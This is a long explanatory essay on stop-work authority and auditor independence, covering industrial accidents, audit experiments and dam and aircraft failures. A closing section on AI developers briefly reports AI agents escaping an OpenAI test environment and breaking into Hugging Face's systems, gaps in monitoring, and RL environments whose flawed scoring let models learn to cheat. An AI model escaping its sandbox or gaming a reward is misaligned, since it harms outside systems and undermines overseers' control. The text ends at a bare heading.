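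Fear was only part of the problem. Hours before the explosion, the people in charge of the well misread a pressure test and concluded that the well was sealed. People who think they have ruled out a danger won't stop work because of it, even if they feel free to speak up.

The federal government made safety management programmes compulsory for offshore operators later in 2010. In 2013 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the offshore safety regulator, added rules on stopping work. Their current text, on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still dates from 2013. It works as follows:

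1. Anyone on the facility, including a contractor's employee, may stop work or decline a task that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The operator's procedures must grant this authority "without fear of reprisal".
2. People who receive the notice must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job makes sure that it stops in an orderly and safe way.
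3. Work may resume when the person with "ultimate work authority", who is in overall charge of the facility, determines that the imminent danger does not exist or has passed. Someone must record that decision in writing as soon as practicable.

One commenter on the proposed rule wanted the task's supervisor to decide whether work could restart. BSEE refused, explaining in the Federal Register (2013) that the person with ultimate work authority was best qualified to decide because they were responsible for overall safety and operations. This takes the decision away from the supervisor whose job is running late. But someone responsible for a rig's operations also has a schedule to keep and, unlike a technical authority, is part of the project.

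Other commenters wanted stop-work programmes to stay voluntary, arguing that in past accidents workers had hesitated to use them for fear of reprisal. BSEE answered that a mandatory programme would promote safety and make everyone aware of their responsibility. That doesn't really address the fear of reprisal, although operators must also post notices on how to report unsafe conditions to BSEE, which accepts anonymous reports.

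The rule covers only imminent danger. The corrosion at Davis-Besse developed over years, and on most days a worker could not have called it an imminent danger. Auditors usually handle slow hazards, but offshore their findings generally don't halt work. In Arctic exploratory drilling, however, BSEE may order a shutdown if an operator's plan for correcting audit findings, or its progress on the plan, is unsatisfactory. BSEE generally responds to a deficient safety programme by citing or fining the operator or moving to disqualify it, though it can separately suspend operations that pose a serious threat.

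### The leaking pipe at Richmond

On 6 August 2012, a corroded pipe ruptured and caught fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The fire endangered 19 workers and led more than 15,000 residents to seek medical attention, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015). The Board investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies.

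Before the pipe ruptured, workers removed insulation from it while it was leaking and the unit was still running. Chevron's policy let any individual stop unsafe work. According to the Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015), some of the workers felt uneasy and recommended shutting the unit down, but none of them formally invoked the authority to stop work.

One worker told investigators that he gave his opinion that they should shut down if they could not isolate the pipe, then left the decision to the head operator and walked away. Another suggested stopping to reconsider, but a manager told him that this was an emergency and the work had to happen at once. The worker said that everyone else seemed to agree, and added, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself".

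Workers at Richmond had successfully used the same authority when someone skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong protective equipment or worked in dangerous weather. But shutting down a refinery unit costs far more than stopping a colleague for a few minutes while he fetches a harness, and it means contradicting the managers gathered round the leak.

The Board recommended deciding in advance which conditions require a shutdown, so that the people at the scene only have to determine whether those conditions exist. A rule that workers must shut down the unit if they cannot isolate a leaking pipe would have settled the question that the first worker left to the head operator. Planners also feel cost pressure when they write such rules, but it is less immediate than the pressure on workers dealing with a leak. Chevron has since adopted a protocol for handling leaks. It agreed with several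 of the Board's findings but said the report misrepresented the refinery's safety culture. Insurance Journal (2015) reported the company's claim that several of its surveys showed employees and contractors felt supported.

### How often workers use the authority

*A Study of Safety Intervention* (EHS Today, 2011) reports the results of an anonymous online survey that the RAD Group, a training and consulting firm, conducted in 2010 with more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries. Of the respondents, 97% said their company let them stop work they saw was unsafe, but they intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they observed.

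When respondents were asked their usual reason for not intervening, about 25% said that the other person would become defensive or angry, and about 20% said that it would make no difference. Both answers had some basis, since people reacted defensively to 27% of interventions and angrily to 16%, and continued the unsafe act after 21%. Interventions therefore stopped about 31 of every 100 unsafe acts at the time.

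The respondents estimated their own behaviour, and people probably remember the times they spoke up more readily than the times they stayed silent. The firm also sells training, and it concluded that employees lack the skill to intervene well. Still, the gap between 97% and 39% is too wide for bad memory alone to explain.

Supervisors' disapproval was not among the main reasons in the survey, though fear of losing a job may matter more when a halt is expensive. At an offshore safety workshop that the National Academies reported on, a speaker named Shah pointed out that people share stories about workers who lost their jobs after stopping work but never hear about those who kept theirs. A few dismissals could discourage many people from stopping work, even if most companies keep their promises. Some workers have sought protection through their unions. United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop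 Work Authority to Prevent Injuries* (2022) draws on a process that a union branch and site managers worked out at Shell's refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) gives a very different picture. Havinga spent three months at a water utility and went out with six repair crews, totalling 10 operators. Crews stopped work on more than half of the days he observed. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, for instance because another crew had better equipment or the job would outlast the shift. They didn't have to justify the decision to anyone, and mostly didn't think of it as a safety decision.

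Written procedures hardly ever stopped these crews. Havinga saw only one job halted over a checklist requirement, that an observer watch for trains, and the operator had remembered it without opening the checklist. Crews thought nobody could meet some of the other checklist items, so handing the job to someone else would not have made it safer.

Havinga and colleagues counted a stop whenever a crew considered not finishing a job as assigned, or decided not to. This is much broader than refusing dangerous work, so their figures do not contradict the survey. The figures do suggest that people stop easily when somebody else can finish the job properly. When a repair was urgent and no other crew was free, the water crews carried on. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) drew on 10 focus groups in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and reached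 a compatible conclusion, that stopping depended on the circumstances around the job as well as on the individual's willingness.

All three studies are about people who do the work or see it going on around them, and none measured how often auditors use a veto. An auditor who wants to halt a plant also can't hand its work to another plant.

### The case for a binding halt

The argument for giving a safety checker a veto, meaning a halt that production managers cannot cancel by themselves, has four premises:

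1. Managers give too little weight to an uncertain accident compared with a certain delay.
2. They can ignore advice without leaving a record.
3. A veto changes the default, because work stays stopped until someone resolves the concern.
4. The checker recognises danger at least as well as the managers do, and is willing to act.

Davis-Besse and the relief-valve example both support the first premise. Evidence from investigations is biased, though, because investigators study the warnings that came before accidents and not those that managers ignored without harm. The relief-valve example avoids this bias because its figures are invented, and in it even a manager who estimated the risk perfectly had a reason to keep the plant running.

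The second premise fits Richmond, where workers gave their advice aloud during an emergency. If the pipe had held, probably nobody would have known that anyone wanted to shut the unit down. The premise fits Davis-Besse less well, because QA's 1999 warning was still on file three years later and managers had not acted on it, so a record alone isn't enough.

A veto makes those who want to proceed prove that doing so is safe, whereas some of the doubters on Starliner felt they had to prove it was unsafe. Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the data are poor, because neither side can prove much and the side with the burden tends to lose.

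The fourth premise is the weakest. The QA representative at Davis-Besse accepted that the reactor head was clean, and the people in charge on Deepwater Horizon believed their pressure test. A veto would not have helped in either case, because nobody with doubts was trying to stop the work. A veto helps when someone knows about the danger but would otherwise lack the power to act, as with the engineers who argued against launching Challenger. It is therefore much less useful if its holder lacks the time, data and expertise to find problems.

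### False alarms, blame and unused powers

A plant that could cause a very large accident can afford many false alarms. In the relief-valve example, where a halt costs $20 million and the worst possible accident would do $5 billion of damage, halts pay for themselves if one in 250 prevents such an accident. If the worst possible accident would do $50 million of damage, two in every five halts would have to prevent one. The case for a veto therefore depends heavily on the size of the hazard, as does the degree of independence that IEC 61508 requires of assessors.

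This calculation slightly overstates the case for the veto, because shutting down and restarting a plant can itself be dangerous, and a crew that has sat through many false alarms may be slow to believe the next one. Short halts help with both problems. A one-day check at the same plant costs $1 million, and if it shows that the valve works, production resumes the next morning.

Another objection is that responsibility will move from the operator to whoever could have stopped the work, as happened after a fire killed four workers at the Tosco Avon refinery in California in 1999. Management stated that workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board replied that planning the job well beforehand would have been more effective than relying on workers to contradict a supervisor once it was under way. Havinga and colleagues note that stop-work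 policies often create a duty to stop, which lets companies hold workers to account after an accident.

Rules can limit this by separating the duty to make work safe from the power to stop it. In the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, the managers remain accountable for meeting requirements that only others can waive. An auditor who fails to stop dangerous work may have done her job badly, but the operator still chose to go ahead with it. The Tosco problem is worst when a company gives its most junior people the power to stop work and then counts that power as a safeguard.

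The last objection is that nobody will use a veto that is too drastic. The NRC drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse but never issued it, though the threat probably made the company shut the plant down about six weeks earlier than it wanted. Regulators do sometimes shut a plant, as happened at Peach Bottom.

Even so, a checker whose only option is to close the whole plant will tolerate a lot before using it. If she can also hold one weld, one batch of parts or one test, she can act without risking her career, and people who see her do this regularly will be less outraged by a larger halt. Stopping was routine for the water crews, which is partly why they did it so readily.

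### Advice that needs a written answer

A compromise is to let executives reject a recommendation to stop work, but only in writing and with a copy to someone who can challenge them. British nuclear operators already have to notify the regulator if they intend to reject their safety committee's advice.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent US federal agency, oversees safety at the Energy Department's defence nuclear facilities. It can investigate and make recommendations, but it can't order the department to do anything. The Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject each recommendation in writing. If the Secretary rejects one, the Board can reaffirm it, and the Secretary must then make a final decision and report it to Congress. A recommendation about an imminent or severe threat also goes to the President.

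Letting checkers recommend a halt, and requiring executives to sign a written answer, meets the objections to a veto fairly well. A mistaken recommendation wastes some staff time but doesn't cause a shutdown, and an executive who rejects a sound one leaves a signed record that can be used against him. Checkers may also speak up sooner if they are not the ones halting a plant. However, a determined executive can write a convincing defense of a bad decision, and work continues while officials draft their answer, which could take weeks.

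The written answer therefore suits slow problems, such as corrosion, a doubtful design or a weak audit programme. It would have been useless for the pipe leak at Richmond. For a fast hazard, it is sensible to stop work first and then require the executive who wants to restart to give reasons in writing. The offshore rule is close to this, but it does not require anyone to send the document to a board or regulator. Adding that requirement would be very little burden for operators.

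### Retaliation and the Hanford waste plant

These powers are of little use to someone who expects to lose her job for using them. In US nuclear power, the NRC's rule 10 CFR 50.7 forbids licensees, applicants and their contractors to discriminate against employees for protected activities. Discrimination covers dismissal and changes to pay or conditions. Protected activities include reporting a possible violation to the employer or the NRC, and refusing to take part in an unlawful practice after telling the employer so. The NRC can fine a company or act against its licence, while employees seek remedies such as reinstatement or back pay from the Labor Department.

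The rule rests on the Energy Reorganization Act, which did not always clearly protect employees who reported problems internally. In 1984 a federal appeals court ruled against Charles Atchison, a quality control inspector at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, because he had reported problems only within the company. Another appeals court took the opposite view in a separate case that year. Congress explicitly protected reports to an employer in 1992. The current standard is fairly favourable to employees. The employee must show that the report contributed to the employer's action, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

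Walter Tamosaitis, a senior engineer at the Waste Treatment Plant at Hanford in Washington State, relied on the same Act. The Energy Department was building the plant to turn radioactive waste into glass. Bechtel ran the project, and Tamosaitis worked for its subcontractor URS. He doubted that the plant's tanks would mix the waste properly. Poor mixing could let flammable hydrogen build up, or let enough plutonium settle in one place to start a nuclear chain reaction.

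Bechtel stood to earn a fee if the project closed the mixing issue by the end of June 2010. Tamosaitis brought a list of about 50 concerns to a meeting that month, and he was removed from the project on 2 July. URS moved him to a basement office with little to do. Both companies denied retaliating.

Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. In Recommendation 2011-1, issued in June 2011, the Board concluded that the behaviour of managers at both the Department of Energy and the contractors deterred people from raising technical safety concerns. It thought Tamosaitis's removal had sent a strong message to other employees. The Board asked the Secretary of Energy to take charge of improving the plant's safety culture. The department accepted the recommendation but disputed some of the findings,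 which the Board stood by.

The written-answer procedure therefore led the department to make a public commitment within months, but the Board could not give Tamosaitis his job back. He had complained to the Labor Department in July 2010, and he sued in federal court in 2011. URS laid him off in 2013. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that he could have a jury trial against URS, and in August 2015 the company's new owner settled for $4.1 million without admitting wrongdoing. A separate state lawsuit against Bechtel, the company whose fee was at stake, failed.

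In 2012, while his case was still in court, the Energy Department halted construction of the plant's pretreatment building, partly because of unresolved questions about mixing, the problem he had raised. He was not compensated until five years after he raised it. In the meantime, colleagues deciding whether to speak up could see only that he had been moved to a basement office and then laid off.

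## Who chooses and pays an outside auditor

A consulting firm that loses a client after an unwelcome report usually has no legal claim to compensation, unlike Tamosaitis, the engineer removed from the Hanford project. Even with a legal claim, he waited five years to be compensated.

Under the auditee-pays model, the organisation under audit chooses and pays its auditor. This can leave an outside auditor more exposed to pressure from the client's schedule than an employee would be. The client decides when the audit starts, how many days it lasts and which parts of the plant it covers, and often sees a draft of the report. An operator can also replace an outside firm by asking for new bids, whereas to remove its own head of quality assurance it has to find a successor who knows the plant, and may have to defend a claim of retaliation.

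Outside firms' other clients and their reputation give them some protection against pressure from any one client. But a reputation for accuracy helps a firm win business only if buyers want accuracy. A company that just needs a certificate to stay open may prefer a firm known for being lenient.

A client can also get a favourable report from honest auditors by asking several of them. Suppose a dam is a borderline case, and each of five competent firms, judging separately, has a 20% chance of calling it stable. If the owner can ask all five in turn until one agrees, the chance of getting a certificate rises from 20% to 67%. The certificate won't show how many firms refused first.

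### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this model comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit. Plants in the category the experiment studied had to hire a certified private firm to do it. The firm's auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The system already had several common safeguards. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for false reports.

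The price of an audit suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them in the treatment group, while the other 240 stayed under the existing rules. The researchers changed four things for the treatment group:

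- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
- A central fund, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

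Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants still audited under the existing rules, without telling the auditors that this could happen. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with the plants' actual emissions.

### False reports and actual pollution

Under the existing rules, the audits were very unreliable. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but repeat readings showed that 59% were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. An auditor who wanted to pass a plant without attracting attention would report a figure in that range.

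Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the existing rules falsely showed compliance. The reforms reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants assigned to it by lottery. The reforms therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, but they had good reason to think the extreme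 readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limits. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power when its own inspectors found pollution slightly above a limit, but it did so in over 70% of cases when they found more than ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

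The researchers tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and bring benefits worth $7,300. The benefit figure depends on rough estimates of the harm from pollution, so the comparison is less reliable than the findings on false reports.

### Four changes in one package

Every plant in the treatment group received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected them to depend on each other. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers. If plants could choose their auditors, a firm would still gain from being known as lenient, even with repeat readings. If the fee did not cover the cost of measurements, a randomly assigned auditor would skip them.

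There is only limited evidence on the separate effects of the four changes, so a government that adopted just one could not count on an 80% drop in false reports. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. But all the treatment plants got the bonus at the same time, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed. Tentative evidence suggests that audit firms reported more accurately at ordinary plants after the colleges had recently checked one of the firm's clients. There is no similar evidence on the separate effects of random assignment or central payment.

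The comparison group's results are discouraging for milder reforms, because those plants already had a client limit, rotation and the threat of decertification. But the regulator gave most audit reports only a cursory review, so the same rules might work better under a regulator that enforced them.

It is also uncertain how well the results apply to safety audits. It is harder for a second engineer to repeat a judgement about a possible accident than to sample the same chimney ten days later. The researchers also suggest that yearly reassignment may not suit auditors of complex organisations, who need time to learn how those organisations work.

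Evidence from finance agrees with the Gujarat results. A study by Strobl and Xia (2011), which Duflo and colleagues cite, compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron-ore mine owned by the company Vale collapsed in Brumadinho, Brazil. The collapse killed 272 people, including two unborn children, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026).

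Under Brazilian rules, a mining company had to submit a declaration twice a year from an outside specialist auditor that each dam was stable. It had to stop operating any dam that lacked one. The declaration worked much like a hold point, except that the company could choose the auditor who signed it.

The main danger was liquefaction, in which wet mining waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Engineers measure a dam's stability by its factor of safety, which is the strength holding it up divided by the forces pushing it towards failure. At 1.0 the dam is about to fail, and engineers commonly wanted at least 1.3 for this type of failure. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) gives a figure of 1.09. Even that figure relied on unreliable water-pressure readings, and nobody had correctly installed the instruments for detecting movement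 inside the dam.

An account published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says an auditor recommended a liquefaction study of the dam in 2010. Engineers did not carry it out until 2014, and they used data from 2005, although Vale had expanded the dam twice since then. Another study in 2016 gave unfavourable results, and experts disagreed about the method. One method showed an imminent risk of failure and another showed that the dam was stable, and the dam received its certificate. In 2017 Vale hired the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, which calculated a factor of safety below the internationally recognised minimum.

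In 2018 a different firm, Tractebel, refused to certify the dam, according to a prosecutors' filing described in Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam*. Vale then told Tractebel that the firm would no longer carry out the regular inspections, citing differences over the criteria for assessing safety. The prosecutors relied on unnamed witnesses. TÜV SÜD's subsidiary declared the dam stable about four months before it collapsed.

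Some of the subsidiary's staff had doubts about the dam. In May 2018 one wrote in an email that everything suggested it would not pass, and in November another wrote that it had "a liquefaction problem" (Fox News, 2019). People suing the company cite messages from May 2018 in which, they say, employees worried about losing contracts with Vale if they refused to certify its dams (Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho*, 2026). If the messages do say this, TÜV SÜD staff were weighing the loss of future fees, as the firm in the relief-valve example was.

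TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. According to TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*, the company said that the declarations complied with the law and technical standards, and that an official inspection in November 2018 had found no safety problem. In an earlier statement, TÜV SÜD said the declaration described the dam's condition when the company sent the document to Vale, and it maintains that the dam was stable then.

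Even if a court accepts that defence and the engineers who signed believed their calculations, the auditee-pays model is still a problem because it let Vale turn to them after another firm had refused to certify the dam. If companies had been required to tell the regulator whenever an auditor declined to certify a dam, and why, the regulator could have compared the two firms' reasoning before the collapse.

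### Lawsuits after the collapse

In April 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Vale with misleading investors about the safety of its dams, alleging that the company had manipulated audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates since 2016 (SEC 2022). Vale settled for $55.9 million, according to an enforcement database at NYU. The dam collapse had cut Vale's market value by more than $4 billion.

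The cases that could decide TÜV SÜD's responsibility are still open. A Brazilian federal court began criminal hearings on 23 February 2026 and planned 76 sessions up to May 2027 (Diario de Pernambuco, *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho*, 2026). The defendants include Vale, TÜV SÜD and former executives. Vale's former president became a defendant again in June, on charges of aggravated homicide and environmental crimes (Estado de Minas, *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações pelo desastre*, 2026).

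In Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors, along with two Brazilian municipalities, are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million. The court began questioning the company's engineers on 2 December 2026 and scheduled further sessions for 3 and 10 December. Último Segundo expects a decision in 2027 at the earliest. A separate criminal case in Germany is moving so slowly that the legal time limit may expire before it concludes.

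### The adviser on the Nimrod

At Brumadinho the client could turn from one firm to another. An independent adviser can also fail when nobody appears to have refused anything.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot air duct. All 14 people aboard died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government and published the Nimrod Review in 2009. He concentrated on the aircraft's safety case, a documented argument that it was acceptably safe, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had prepared a few years earlier. Preparing it should have revealed the danger, but BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and did not make clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how much work was unfinished.

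QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser to the Ministry's project team and endorsed the safety case. Haddon-Cave concluded that QinetiQ had never clarified its role, had sent a poorly briefed representative to a crucial meeting and had approved BAE's work without properly reading the reports.

QinetiQ was independent of BAE, but it worked for the project team, which wanted the safety case finished and was inclined to assume that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe. An adviser in that position can go along with its client without being threatened, just by doing a little less work than the job requires.

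QinetiQ might have been more willing to object if a central fund had paid it, but someone would still have had to make it read the reports. A re-check would have taken little work, because with 40% of the hazards open, a reader who picked five at random would have had more than a 90% chance of finding at least one that was open.

### Comparing the remedies

Most proposed remedies deal with one way in which a client can influence its auditor, and leave others open.

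| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random or regulator assignment | the client can't choose a lenient firm | a regulator may feel pressure too, and a lottery may pick a firm that doesn't know the plant |
| Pooled industry funding | one client can't withhold the fee | the industry may control the pool |
| Limit on income from one client | the firm can afford to lose any one client | leniency may still attract other clients |
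| Cooling-off period | auditors can't expect a job with the client soon afterwards | the client can still renew the firm's contract |
| Rotation | a new firm looks at the plant afresh | the client chooses the new firm, which must learn the plant |
| Re-checks | someone may discover a false finding quickly | judgements are harder to repeat than measurements |
| Legal liability | staying silent can cost the firm more than speaking up | cases take years, and small firms can't pay large damages |

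The relief-valve example shows roughly how strong these measures are. The auditing firm expected to lose $320,000 in future fees if it reported the faulty valve. Random assignment removes that loss, provided the firm's chance of future work does not depend on what it reports. A limit on income from one client makes the loss easier to bear but doesn't reduce it. A cooling-off period for individual auditors prevents a different conflict and doesn't affect this loss.

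Liability must be very large to be enough on its own. If the valve has a 1% chance of causing an accident, silence costs the audit firm as much as reporting only if the firm expects to lose $32 million after an accident. Few firms that charge $200,000 for an audit could pay that much without insurance, and an insurer might then take over some of the checking.

Re-checks can achieve the same result with a smaller penalty, because they can reveal an unreported fault before it causes an accident. In the original example, the auditor still gains $220,000 by staying silent, even after allowing for the expected cost of blame. If another engineer re-checks one audit in five and would certainly find the fault, a penalty of $1.1 million would cancel that gain. Losing its licence to audit might cost a firm that much. In practice the engineer might miss the faulty valve too, so the penalty or the number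 of re-checks would have to be higher.

Rotation is probably the weakest of these remedies if the client still chooses the next firm, and it may even help a client that wants a more lenient one. Still, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for compulsory rotation of company auditors in the debate that led to the US accounting reforms of 2002, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not adopt it.

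Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply several of these ideas to AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

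### Pooled funding at INPO

The US nuclear industry has the best-known example of pooled funding. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, and pay for it with membership dues. About every two years, INPO sends a team of its own staff and experts on loan from other operators to evaluate each plant. The team gives the plant a grade, which INPO shares privately with the industry's chief executives.

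A plant manager can't replace INPO with a more lenient evaluator, and a bad grade has a financial cost because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own jointly, considers INPO's evaluations when it sets premiums. Unlike a single client that wants a certificate, the other operators who fund INPO have a strong interest in an honest grade. US law makes them all contribute if damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the insurance of the plant responsible, and a serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor.

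However, inspectors can be lenient when the industry they inspect pays them. Executives from the member companies sit on INPO's board, and engineers on loan have the same reason to be lenient as SUBSAFE's visiting auditors. The Peach Bottom plant shows both the limits and the strength of this arrangement. INPO criticised the plant privately for years without getting its problems fixed. The NRC shut it in 1987 after operators had slept on duty. In early 1988 INPO's president sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the owner's chairman and president both left that year.

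Critics object most to the secrecy. INPO does not publish its plant evaluations or grades, so people living near a reactor can't find out if it got a poor grade. An anti-nuclear group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued the NRC for INPO reports that the agency held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them.

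INPO's defenders argue that staff speak more frankly when their words will stay private. This is a good argument for protecting interviews, but a weaker one for hiding every grade indefinitely. Outsiders can't currently check whether the plants INPO praised went on to have fewer serious problems, but they could if it published grades after, say, five years.

Other industries might find INPO hard to copy, because US nuclear operators are few, run similar equipment and mostly do not compete for the same customers. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the presidential commission recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute like INPO, and warned against placing it under the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. But the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within that group.

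### The EPA's rule for chemical plants

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to regulate the auditor's independence directly in its chemical-accident rule of March 2024. Facilities that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals must audit their compliance with the accident-prevention rules every three years, but may use their own staff. The 2024 rule requires a facility that has had a reportable accident to use a third party for its next scheduled audit.

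The auditors must be competent and act impartially. They may not benefit financially from the audit's outcome, apart from payment for auditing services, and they must sign a conflict-of-interest statement. They may not take a job with the operator for two years after submitting the report. A retired employee who still draws a company pension can qualify, which keeps some experienced people available.

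These criteria would stop an operator from offering an auditor a bonus for a clean report, or a job the following month. But the operator still chooses and pays the auditor, and the criteria seem to permit the benefit that matters most in the relief-valve example, a renewed audit contract, because it counts as payment for auditing services. The EPA could reduce this problem by assigning auditors from an approved list, or by having another auditor repeat a sample of the work.

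The rule may not last long enough for anyone to learn how well it works. The EPA adopted a similar requirement in 2017 and repealed it in 2019. It gave plants until 10 May 2027 to comply with the new version, then announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the whole rule. In 2026 the criteria were not yet binding on any chemical plant.

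## Release schedules and the power to halt work inside AI developers

A frontier AI developer does several kinds of work that someone might need to halt. OpenAI describes three stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In research, engineers train and test a model inside sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to limit what the model can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, and in external deployment, the company releases it to customers. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

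The power to delay a release covers only the last of these. In July 2026, AI agents (models that work through tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. This happened during testing, when a committee that could only delay releases would have had no power to intervene.

### What a halt costs a developer

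OpenAI's halts in 2026 mostly affected reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI estimates that monitoring, an ongoing expense, adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

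Idle computers are probably not the largest loss from a halt. Suppose a hypothetical training cluster costs $3 million a day. A two-week halt wastes $42 million if all the machines stand idle, but only $10.5 million if other projects can use three-quarters of them. A chemical plant can't switch to other work so easily. After the July attack, OpenAI restored research jobs one at a time, so some resumed while others waited.

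Lost time is hard to make up at AI developers because they release models often. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. An 11-day halt takes up a tenth of that interval, and a month-long halt more than a quarter. During a halt, customers may move to a rival with a better model.

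OpenAI made this point itself around the start of December 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The company said it had halted training in September despite losing ground to competitors. It proposed common capability thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, so that cautious companies would not suffer commercially. OpenAI would benefit from rules that slowed its rivals, so it has a reason to stress these losses.

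### Evidence that schedules squeeze testing

According to the newsletter mtslive, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-4 by seven months for alignment testing, which checks that a model behaves as intended. That delay is nearly twice the current interval between releases. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, down from several months. The company replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Both accounts may be true, since automation can shorten a test without weakening it, but it doesn't give testers more time to investigate odd results.

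That month OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for catastrophic dangers and deciding what safeguards they need. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version, the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by the spring of 2026 it was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than its systems could vet them. These environments are practice tasks with a way of scoring the result, and a model can learn to cheat if the scoring is flawed. When Anthropic stopped to check, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had also dismissed some automated warnings as false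 alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

A reviewer with a growing queue has a reason to clear it quickly even when nobody pressures her, though Anthropic did not say that reviewers dismissed warnings because of a deadline. The company's account is fairly credible because it had little to gain by inventing this problem.

OpenAI has admitted a comparable gap. Before the July attack, it did not monitor every training or test run in which a model could use tools, because it concentrated on those it considered riskiest. It is unclear whether schedule or cost influenced that choice.

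### California's lawsuit

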